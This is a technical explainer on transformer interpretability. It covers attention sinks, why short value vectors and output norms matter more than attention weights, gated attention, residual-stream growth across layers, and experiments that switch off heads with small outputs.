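In most heads, a large average weight on the separator went with short transformed vectors, so the product of weight and length stayed small. The correlations pool all 144 heads, so they partly reflect differences between heads. An appendix to the paper describes the second variable as the weighted norm instead of the plain length, probably by mistake, because the weighted norm includes the weight as a factor and is unlikely to be uncorrelated with it for ordinary tokens.

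Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common word first. Averaged over all heads, a word's rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. Rarer words therefore tend to have longer vectors but don't receive noticeably more attention. Without the special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as BERT discounting common, less informative words. That agrees with the result for word embeddings in the previous section, but frequency is only a rough measure of information. For example, "not" is very common but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

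### Why the attention has to go somewhere

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head can't lower all of them at once. If it spreads them evenly over irrelevant text, it writes the average of the transformed vectors, which usually isn't zero. To write almost nothing, it needs contributions that cancel, or it must put nearly all the weight on a source whose transformed vector is very short.

Suppose source 0 is such a token, and let $\bar h_i$ be the output the head would produce if the softmax left that source out. Then

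$$h_i = \alpha_{i0}\,f(x_0) + (1-\alpha_{i0})\,\bar h_i \;\approx\; (1-\alpha_{i0})\,\bar h_i$$

where the approximation holds if $f(x_0)$ is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor $1-\alpha_{i0}$ as an implicit gate. If $s_j$ is the head's score for source $j$ before the softmax, the gate is

$$1-\alpha_{i0} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq 0} e^{s_j} - s_0\Big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

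For example, suppose source 0 scores 9 and 99 other tokens score 0. Source 0 gets 98.8% of the attention weight, so the head writes only 1.2% of $\bar h_i$. If one of the other tokens scores 12 instead, the gate rises to 95% and the head writes almost all of $\bar h_i$. The same head can therefore be inactive at one position and active at the next.

When one source takes nearly all the weight, the output can be small only if that source's own vector is short, because the other sources have too little weight to cancel a long one. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that if a source receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, no vector is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then the source's vector is no longer than $(\delta+\epsilon V)/(1-\epsilon)$. For example, with 95% of the weight on one source, a maximum vector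 length of 5 and an output no longer than 0.1, that source's vector can't be longer than 0.37.

In one kind of task, a model must compute something when a trigger token appears and nothing at other positions. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on the fixed first token at every position without a trigger. A model with ReLU attention, in which the attention weights needn't sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly without doing this. The proof doesn't extend to models with many layers.

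Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied how training produces this arrangement. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after "t", "e" or a space it was a copy of the character before that one. The feed-forward block learned the usual rule and the attention head learned to copy. When there was nothing to copy, the head attended to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose transformed vector was the shortest. Guo and colleagues show that during training a short vector draws more attention to the token, which in turn shortens the vector further.

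Their analysis of a simplified model, in which the head writes directly to the logits, also explains why the vector gets short. When attention to the first token is very strong, training pushes that token's vector towards one whose entries are all equal. Adding such a vector doesn't change the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. With 64 characters and random starting values, the resulting vector is typically about an eighth of its original length. In this example, the norm is small because training removes the vector's effect on the prediction, and the derivation doesn't involve information about the input.

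### Attention sinks in later language models

In models that predict the next token, the first token usually has the same role as the separator in BERT. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. On natural text, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B met this criterion. Which token comes first matters little, since 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still had a sink when the input was a random string of tokens.

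In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's residual stream vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its value vectors are much shorter. This is possible because layer normalisation removes the extra length before the head reads the stream. A large norm in the stream therefore does not indicate how much a head will move from that position.

Later work found the same combination of strong attention and short value vectors in other models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose value norms are ordinary until layer 22 and then closely follow the first token's low norms. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds a special sink token to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of generating text from left to right. After fine-tuning, the added token received a large share of the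 attention in the middle layers, where its value vectors were much shorter than average.

These observations alone can't establish that heads use a sink because its value vector is short. Gu and colleagues tested this by setting the length themselves. They trained models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an additional key to attend to, with a fixed value vector attached. They then varied the length of that vector:

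| Length of the fixed value vector | Heads with a sink on the added key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

Heads stopped attending to the added key as its value vector got longer, and many attended to the first token again. The loss hardly changed, so the models seem to have learned an equally good solution each time. This is the best evidence for the no-op account in language models, because the experiment varies the vector's length directly.

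Gu and colleagues also removed the requirement that weights sum to 1. With sigmoid weights and no normalisation, fewer than 1% of heads had a sink, compared with 18% in the standard model. When they restored the normalisation but kept the sigmoid, 30% of heads had one. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and slightly raised the loss.

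Whether a head does nothing can depend on the text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. They call the head dormant on Wikipedia and active on code, and switching it off harms predictions mainly on code. They also followed the training of OLMo-7B through its published checkpoints. In layer 24, the share of attention on the sink tokens rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1. The transformed vectors of those tokens shrank well below those of other tokens, most clearly between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps.

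Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Sinks in the first group have value norms below a fifth of the ordinary level, while those in the second have ordinary value norms and add a shared vector at many positions. The attention patterns look alike, so a researcher needs the norm to distinguish the two groups. Replacing the values in the first group with zero barely changed the model's final representations, but replacing them with the value of an ordinary token changed them much more. Heads that attend to these sinks therefore rely on the sinks' values being close to zero.

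### Gates that let a head write nothing

If heads use sinks to avoid writing, then giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by multiplying each head's output by a gate before the output projection:

$$z_i' = z_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised stream at the receiving position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each gate value lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 nearly erases the corresponding entry. The head can now attend to any token and still write almost nothing.

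Qiu and colleagues trained several variants with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and measured the average share of attention on the first token:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate value for each entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Values shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
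| Values that don't depend on the input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Values that can't fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The differences between gates fit the no-op account well. A gate that can't close barely changes the sink, and one that closes equally for all heads or all inputs only partly replaces it. The gate in the second row also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that gates dependent on the current stream vector sharply reduced sinks in 7-billion-parameter models.

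In the gated models, the head outputs become small only at the gate. Their entries had an average absolute value of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the value in the ungated baseline. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate may therefore filter out irrelevant material, as the sink does.

In a gated model, researchers have to measure output norm after the gate, since the vector before it is about 14 times larger on average and most of it never reaches the residual stream. Gating also makes attention weights misleading in a new way. They still sum to 1, as *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out, so a head may attend strongly to a relevant word whose contribution the gate then erases. The same paper reports that developers now use this kind of gating in production models.

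Another method adds a learned constant $e^{b}$ to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by $\sigma(\log\sum_j e^{s_j} - b)$. This is the implicit gate described above, with $b$ in place of the sink's score and a zero vector in place of its value vector, so the head can produce a small output without attending to a real token with a short value vector.

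*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence on gating comes from a model with 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while developers now deploy models with different architectures and longer contexts. Gates also don't replace every kind of sink, only those that let a head write nothing. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image model, sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks that add a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

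### Whether a small contribution means little information

Like Kobayashi and colleagues, the later studies of sinks mostly measured the size of a contribution or its effect on predictions, not information. There is still a good argument that sinks contribute little information. Sun and colleagues show that in several Llama and Qwen models, layer normalisation turns the vectors of sink tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever the tokens are. In all seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary, when placed first, produced the extreme activations that cause this. The value vector at such a position can therefore carry almost no information about which token is there, even if it is long.

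Whether a head attends to the sink can still be informative, like the missing output in the previous section's negation example. If a head like the one in Llama 2-7B always wrote nothing on prose and always wrote something on code, a zero output would identify prose as reliably as a nonzero output would identify code. A no-op adds nothing to the residual stream, but whether it occurs can depend on the whole context.

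*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that sink values shouldn't be treated as redundant just because they are small. In the models it studies, the keys and values of sink tokens have smaller norms than those of other tokens, but they have a definite structure and aren't uniformly close to zero. Letting more of the context flow into the sink positions consistently improved performance. This is evidence that small vectors can be useful, but it doesn't measure how many bits they carry.

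The translation experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closer to a test of information, because it compares the model's word pairings with alignments made independently by human annotators. They trained a German-to-English transformer with six decoder layers of four heads each, using five random seeds. The model uses attention to read the German sentence while it produces the English one. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest weighted value norm. To score a whole layer, they added up its heads' attention weights, or added up the heads' vectors and took the norm of the sum.

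At each step, the model takes in one English word and predicts the next, so there are two words to which the German word might correspond. The table gives the alignment error rate for both, with lower numbers meaning better agreement with the annotators:

| Method | Word taken in | Word predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Norm, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
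| Weight, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norm, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Norm, layer with the largest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 |
| Norm, head with the largest average norm | 35.5 | 87.1 |

The norm gives a lower error rate than the weight in every direct comparison. Its best error rate is also lower than that of fast_align, a standard alignment program (28.4), but higher than that of GIZA++, another such program (21.0). Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the advantage over weights mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which received heavy weights but had short transformed vectors. The gap between norms and weights was wider in a model with eight heads per layer, where the best-layer error rates for the input word were 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms.

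Within a layer, the largest contribution tends to come from the word that a human would call relevant. This supports using the norm to identify which source a layer draws on, but it doesn't show how many bits the contribution carries, because the test uses only the position of the largest norm, not its size.

The last two rows of the table compare whole layers and heads by norm, and the result depends on whether the word considered is the one taken in or the one predicted. For the word taken in, the layer with the largest average norm was the best layer. The head with the largest norm scored between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five runs and 77.5 in the other, which explains its poorer average. For the word predicted, choosing the layer or head with the largest norm gave the worst results in the table. Across the heads of one model, a larger norm went with lower error for the word taken in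 (rank correlation −0.44) and higher error for the word predicted (0.56).

Kobayashi and colleagues left this contrast for future work, but there is a likely explanation. A head's norm doesn't depend on which English word the researcher compares it with. The heads with the largest norms are in an early layer and mostly attend to the German counterpart of the English word just fed in, which is usually the wrong match for the next English word. Their outputs are therefore informative about the input word but nearly useless for aligning the next one.

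## Comparing output norms across layers

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, and each block reads only a normalised copy of the stream. A head output of a given norm therefore tends to change that copy less in a late layer than in an early one. Researchers correct for this in several ways, all of them incomplete. The corrected figures also need careful interpretation, because layer outputs add up in the stream, which makes late outputs look small even if every layer writes vectors of equal norm.

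### How the residual stream grows

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analyses. In some EleutherAI models, the norm falls across part of the network.

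Addition alone makes growth likely. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work through a simple case in which the stream starts with length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After $l$ additions, the stream's length is

$$\|R_l\| = \sqrt{1+l}$$

Outputs that point partly along the residual stream lengthen it faster than orthogonal outputs do, and the stream shrinks only if outputs point against it. If every output is orthogonal to the stream and as long as the initial stream, the tenth addition lengthens the stream by 4.9% and the fortieth by only 1.2%. Steady growth of 4.5% requires outputs that get longer with depth.

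Normalisation removes the stream's length, so a longer stream can't by itself make a block's outputs longer. Later outputs are longer either because the later weights are larger or because of some property that survives normalisation, such as the number of features in the stream. The evidence from GPT-2 XL favours larger weights. The heads' OV matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and feed-forward outputs grow steadily from layer 30 to layer 43 even when the inputs are random and of a fixed size. This explanation is incomplete, because random inputs give much longer outputs than real text does.

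It is less clear why training favours this growth. A plausible guess is that writing each new vector slightly longer than the last shrinks the share of the stream taken up by older vectors, which are hard to erase. To erase one, a block would have to write its exact opposite without access to the stream's length. The measurements on GPT-2 XL don't test this guess.

The growth rate also doesn't measure how much a layer writes. A layer that lengthens the stream by 4.5% could have an output 4.5% as long as the stream if the two point in the same direction, or about 30% as long if they are at right angles.

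### What normalisation does to an added vector

Most current models use a form of layer normalisation called RMSNorm. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, write it as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(R) = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma \odot \frac{R}{\|R\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the stream vector and $\gamma$ holds a learned gain for each entry. The original LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. Since $R/\|R\|$ always has length 1, a block responds only to the direction of the stream, and a head can affect later blocks only by turning it.

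If a head output $h$ is at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by an angle of

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\|h\|}{\|R\|}$$

A head output of length 5 turns a residual stream of length 50 by at most 5.7 degrees and a stream of length 500 by at most 0.57 degrees. An output that points exactly along the stream doesn't turn it at all, however long the output is.

The same difficulty arises between positions in a single layer. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block can write nearly the same output to two residual stream vectors with similar directions but different lengths, and that this output changes the direction of the shorter vector more. Averaging raw norms over positions counts the two outputs equally.

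### Dividing by the norm of the stream

The most direct correction is the relative norm,

$$\frac{\|h_i\|}{\|R_i\|}$$

where $R_i$ is the stream at position $i$ just before the addition. The two outputs in the example above get scores of 0.1 and 0.01, which reflects the tenfold difference in their effect. However, an output of length 5 that points along the stream of length 50 also scores 0.1, although later blocks won't notice it. The ratio needs a measure of direction beside it.

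Unusually long residual stream vectors can distort the averages. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual size. If a researcher averaged the output norms and the stream norms over a 100-token text and then divided the first average by the second, that one position would reduce the result to about a quarter of the ratio at an ordinary position. Computing the ratio at each position before averaging largely avoids this.

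The relative norm measures an output's share of the stream when the head writes it, which matters for the blocks that read the stream soon afterwards. It isn't the right correction for comparing heads' direct contributions to the logits. Those depend on the final stream, where the last normalisation divides every layer's output by the same number. An early and a late output that both have length 5 then have equal weight, even if their relative norms were 0.1 and 0.01. For this comparison, raw norms measured after the output projection are already on a common scale.

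### Dividing by the average of the layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare each head with the other heads in its layer. If $n_k$ is the average output norm of head $k$ and the layer has $H$ heads, the score is

$$\frac{n_k}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{H} n_m}$$

Raw norms differ greatly with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Each head's output norm is therefore divided by the layer's average, so a threshold of 0.1 selects heads whose outputs are less than a tenth as long as that average.

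Dividing by the average removes any factor that affects every head in the layer equally, and it doesn't require measuring the stream. It also makes the average score in every layer exactly 1, so the scores can't show that a whole layer does little. Heads that all write vectors of length 0.001 score the same as heads that all write vectors of length 10. One very active head can also make the others look less active. In a layer of 32 heads that each have a norm of 1, raising one head's norm to 33 halves the scores of the other 31, although their outputs haven't changed. Despite these defects, the score works well for finding heads that researchers can switch off, as the next section describes.

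Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the comparison within a layer. They project each source's contribution onto $o$, the combined output of all the heads in the layer. Summed over sources, a head's share is

$$c_k = \frac{\langle o, h_k\rangle}{\|o\|^2}$$

Suppose three heads write along one line, with values of 10, −9 and 2, so the combined output is 3. Their shares of that output are 3.33, −3 and 0.67. The first two heads have the longest outputs, but the negative share shows that they mostly cancel. The shares still sum to 1 in every layer, so this measure can't detect an inactive layer either.

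Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on individual tokens by zeroing the tokens' transformed vectors in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Dividing the weighted value norm by the length of the layer's output only marginally improved its predictions of which tokens mattered, while taking direction into account helped much more.

### Measuring after the next normalisation

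A head's contribution can also be expressed in the units that the next block reads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, show that LayerNorm splits exactly into one term for each vector in the sum, plus a constant. If $y$ is the whole stream after the addition, the head's term is

$$\tilde h = \frac{h - m(h)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

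where $m(h)$ is the mean of the entries of $h$ and $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $y$. For RMSNorm, the mean disappears and the root mean square of $y$ replaces $s(y)$. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea by saving the scale factors from an ordinary run and reusing them for each head's contribution.

If all the gains were 1, the RMSNorm version would be the relative norm multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, with the new output included in the stream's length. The gains improve on this by giving more weight to the entries that the next block amplifies. But every later block has its own gains and reads a different stream, so the same head output has a different norm after each normalisation.

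Menary and colleagues emphasise that the divisor depends on everything in the stream. If another head writes a longer vector, this head's measured contribution usually falls even though its own output hasn't changed. Saved scale factors also don't show what would happen if the head were removed. Suppose a head's output is as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. Removing that output would make everything else 41% larger in the next block's input, which the head's own term doesn't include.

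### How much attention changes the stream in BERT

BERT normalises the stream after each addition instead of before each block, so the stream returns to a standard size and doesn't accumulate length in the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues used their decomposition to find how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions. They call this the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}\|}$$

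The context part is what the heads bring from other positions. The other part comes from the position's own previous vector, either through the residual connection or through a head that attends to its own position.

The result depends greatly on what the analysis includes:

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of attention contributions alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
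| Weights, assuming attention and the residual connection count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention changes the vectors much less than earlier analyses assumed. The amount of mixing varies widely, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Larger models also mix less in each layer, with an average of 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

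Attention's share is smaller partly because the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. The heads also give large weights to tokens with short transformed vectors, as the previous section described. The gains in the normalisation step then reduce attention's share further.

Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the two norms as amounts of information from the context and from the original vector. This interpretation fits the results at positions where BERT has to predict a masked word, since context matters more there. The ratio at those positions rises to between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15% to 20% overall. But the ratio measures context's share of the vector's length, so an average of 18.8% doesn't mean that 18.8% of the information comes from context.

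### Contributions by layer in recent models

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, measured the norm of each layer's combined attention output in LLaMA-13B relative to the norm of the residual stream. The ratio fell from about 1.4 in the first layer to 0.08 in the fortieth and last. They conclude that deep attention layers learn during training to suppress their outputs.

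The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion. Under the simple model of Figliolia and Millidge, where the initial vector and every attention and feed-forward output have the same length and are at right angles, the ratio falls almost as far:

| Layer | Measured in LLaMA-13B | Equal outputs at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.58–0.38 |
| 5–16 | about 0.3 | 0.33–0.18 |
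| 23–39 | below 0.15 | 0.15–0.11 |
| 40 | about 0.08 | 0.11 |

The comparison shows that most of the decline could occur even if no layer's output were smaller, although real outputs differ in length and are not at right angles. Saikumar and Varghese also argue that the attention output must approach zero because adding it barely changes the stream's direction. The direction would also barely change if the output stayed the same length while the stream grew, or if the output pointed along the stream.

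Gahtan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using their measure, effective depth, which estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through. Even if every layer made an equal addition at right angles to all the others, the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured were 20% to 44% below this reference value, largely because the layers' additions were similar to each other. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating a low effective depth as evidence that a model isn't using its layers.

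Accumulation alone does not seem to explain the drop in relative norms halfway through the Llama 3.1 models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these norms in the 70-billion-parameter version on ten maths problems. The contributions were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all in attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Simple accumulation would produce a smooth decline. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions showed the same drop. Later layers in the Qwen 3 models kept up their contributions better, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

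The direction of the outputs also changed near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. In much of the first half, outputs pointed partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features, while in the second half they pointed partly along it. An output of a given length changes the stream's direction less when the two are partly aligned, so the relative norm probably understates the difference between the halves.

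Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions for later tokens, but these layers were as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. Their small relative norms therefore reflected a different role, and judging the layers by those norms would have underestimated their influence on that prediction.

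Figliolia and Millidge tested whether growth of the residual stream limits what late layers can do. They trained models of 18 to 40 layers, each with 900 million parameters, in which every output is at right angles to the stream and its size is set relative to the stream's norm. These models had lower training loss than ordinary ones at every depth, and the advantage was largest in the deepest models. The total angle by which the layers turned the stream rose roughly in line with depth, whereas in ordinary models it levelled off. This suggests that late layers could do more if the stream's norm were smaller, although the new design changed several things at once.

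Figliolia and Millidge note that normalising attention outputs can harm ordinary models, perhaps because the norm encodes information retrieved from the context. They saw no such harm when they normalised the outputs in their own models, but they rescaled the combined output of all the heads, so the relative norms of the heads' outputs within a layer could still carry information.

### Models that rescale what heads write

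Some models rescale attention output before adding it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises the combined output of each layer's heads, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) sets out. Each head therefore adds its output divided by the root mean square of the layer's combined output and multiplied by the gains. Doubling the output of every head in a layer leaves what they add unchanged, so raw norms from different layers aren't comparable even as lengths of the vectors added. The Beam model also normalises each block's output, with gains that start at $1/\sqrt{L}$ for a model with $L$ layers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

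*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that the developers of the Kimi models replace the plain sum because each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows, a problem they call dilution. In their 93-layer model Kimi K3, each block reads a learned weighted combination of at most nine vectors. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) lists these as the original token vector, summaries of earlier groups of layers, and the running sum of the current group. A head's share of what a later block reads then depends on that block's weights, so there is no single stream norm to divide the head's output by.

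## Experiments that switch off heads with small outputs

If a head with a small output does little, a model should work almost as well when researchers replace that output with zero. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 14 language models and found that, on average, they could switch off 12.2% of a model's heads and keep its exam accuracy within 1% of the original. That figure uses whichever method of scoring heads worked best for each model, usually the output norm. The experiments are good evidence that a model can do without small outputs on the text it is reading, but much weaker evidence about large outputs, which the researchers removed only when a random baseline happened to select them.

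### Twelve ways to score a head

In *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) first used two scores and six models. The later version, from the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses 12 scores and 14 models. The models come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

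The 12 scores are six measurements, each used both raw and divided by the layer average. Two use only attention weights: the average weight on the first token, and the average entropy of the attention pattern, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Two use the norms of value vectors, one for the first token and one averaged over all tokens. The other two use the head's output before the projection, one at the last position and one averaged over all positions.

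If head $k$ produces the vector $z_i^{(k)}$ at position $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens, its average head output norm is

$$n_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|z_i^{(k)}\big\|$$

The layer-normalised form is the ratio from the previous section, $n_k$ divided by the layer's average. It is unrelated to the model's layer normalisation. A head counts as inactive if its score is below a chosen threshold.

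The code scores the heads separately for each exam question, so each question has its own set of removed heads. It computes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, scores them, sets the outputs of the inactive heads to zero and continues to the next layer. Scores in later layers are therefore based on a stream that earlier removals have changed. This saves no computation, because the code must compute each output before scoring it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried seven thresholds for each scoring method, removing at most about 30% of the heads, and compared the results with removing heads at random.

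### How many heads the models could do without

The main benchmark was MMLU, which has 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, averaged over the 14 models:

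| Benchmark | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores | Models where layer-normalised output norm was best | Models where first-token attention was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% | 8 | 3 |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% | 5 | 3 |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% | 7 | 2 |

On MMLU, the layer-normalised output norm was among the top three scores in 13 of the 14 models. The entropy of the attention pattern was not the best score in any model on any of the three benchmarks. In the three models where the researchers compared the norms before and after the output projection, they could switch off more than 8% of heads using either norm, compared with 2.6% using first-token attention.

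The norm's threshold also needed less adjustment between tasks. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, the threshold for the layer-normalised norm had to be 0.457 on MMLU, 0.435 on PIQA and 0.473 on WinoGrande. The threshold for first-token attention had to be 0.077, 0.265 and 0.109 on the same tasks. The heads selected by the norm were spread similarly across the layers on all three tasks, whereas first-token attention selected mostly late heads on MMLU and many early ones on PIQA.

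At a threshold of 0.457, a head counts as inactive even if its output is almost half as long as the layer's average. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct answered MMLU questions about as well with 19.5% of its heads switched off, so the removable heads included many whose output was not negligible.

### How large the norm's advantage is

The 12.2% figure uses the best of 11 scores for each model, while the 4.6% comes from a single score. This favours the group of 11 even if all the scores are equally good. However, we can put limits on the average for the layer-normalised output norm alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give its MMLU results for the eight models where it was best and for Qwen2.5-3B, where it allowed 7.3%. If it had allowed no removals in the other five models, its average over all 14 would still be 8.8%, almost twice the 4.6% for first-token attention. Its average can't be higher than 12.1%,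 because in those five models it can't have allowed more removals than the best score did.

The study's earlier version compared the two scores directly. On average across six models and four multiple-choice benchmarks, using the layer-normalised norm allowed 18.7% of heads to be switched off within the same 1% limit, compared with 11.3% using first-token attention. The norm allowed more heads to be switched off in all six models, but the difference was only half a percentage point in Llama-3.1-8B.

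Much of the remaining gap comes from the OLMo 2 family, whose three fine-tuned versions had the largest differences on MMLU. Together with the base model, they are four successive stages in the training of one model. Fine-tuning barely changed how their scores were distributed, so they are close to one model counted four times. Without them, the averages are 10.3% for the best of the 11 scores and 5.9% for first-token attention.

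First-token attention does badly in OLMo 2 because that model divides its sink attention between the first token and a later one. Qwen2.5-7B uses the second token as its sink. A score based only on first-token attention misses heads that attend to sinks elsewhere, but the output norm detects them wherever the sink is, because short value vectors give a short output. The MMLU prompts were also about 3,000 tokens long, so more tokens competed with the first for attention. The results are therefore strong evidence against using first-token attention to find inactive heads, but weaker evidence against using attention weights in general.

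Heads that attend mostly to the first token seem safe to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing those with high first-token attention consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy. This is compatible with the low figures above, because a head can be dispensable without attending to the first token. A threshold on first-token attention therefore finds some inactive heads but misses many others.

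### From small outputs to large ones

The study used all the scores only to remove heads that looked inactive. Testing whether large outputs are important would also require removing the heads with the largest norms and those in the middle of the range, to see whether the damage grows with the norm. The study therefore supports the inference that a head with a small output can be removed, but not that a head with a large output is important.

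The random baseline adds a little evidence, since most randomly chosen heads have larger outputs than the ones the norm selects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. Accuracy fell by 0.2% on MMLU and by 6.0% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for which the model writes out a solution. The GSM8K figure varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.8). In the earlier version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 26.8% of the heads in the same model, or about 270, with GSM8K accuracy within 1% of the original. Unlike the random test, they chose new heads for each text, but the contrast suggests that the norm is much better than chance at finding heads the model doesn't need. It doesn't show whether a head with three times the average norm matters more than one with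 twice the average.

That GSM8K experiment is also the main evidence about generated text. In the three models tested, between 16% and 27% of heads could be switched off when selected by output norm. The three benchmarks in the table above are all multiple-choice, so the model only has to score a few fixed answers in a single run. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues leave a fuller study of generation for future work, and warn that wrongly removing one head could spoil everything the model writes afterwards.

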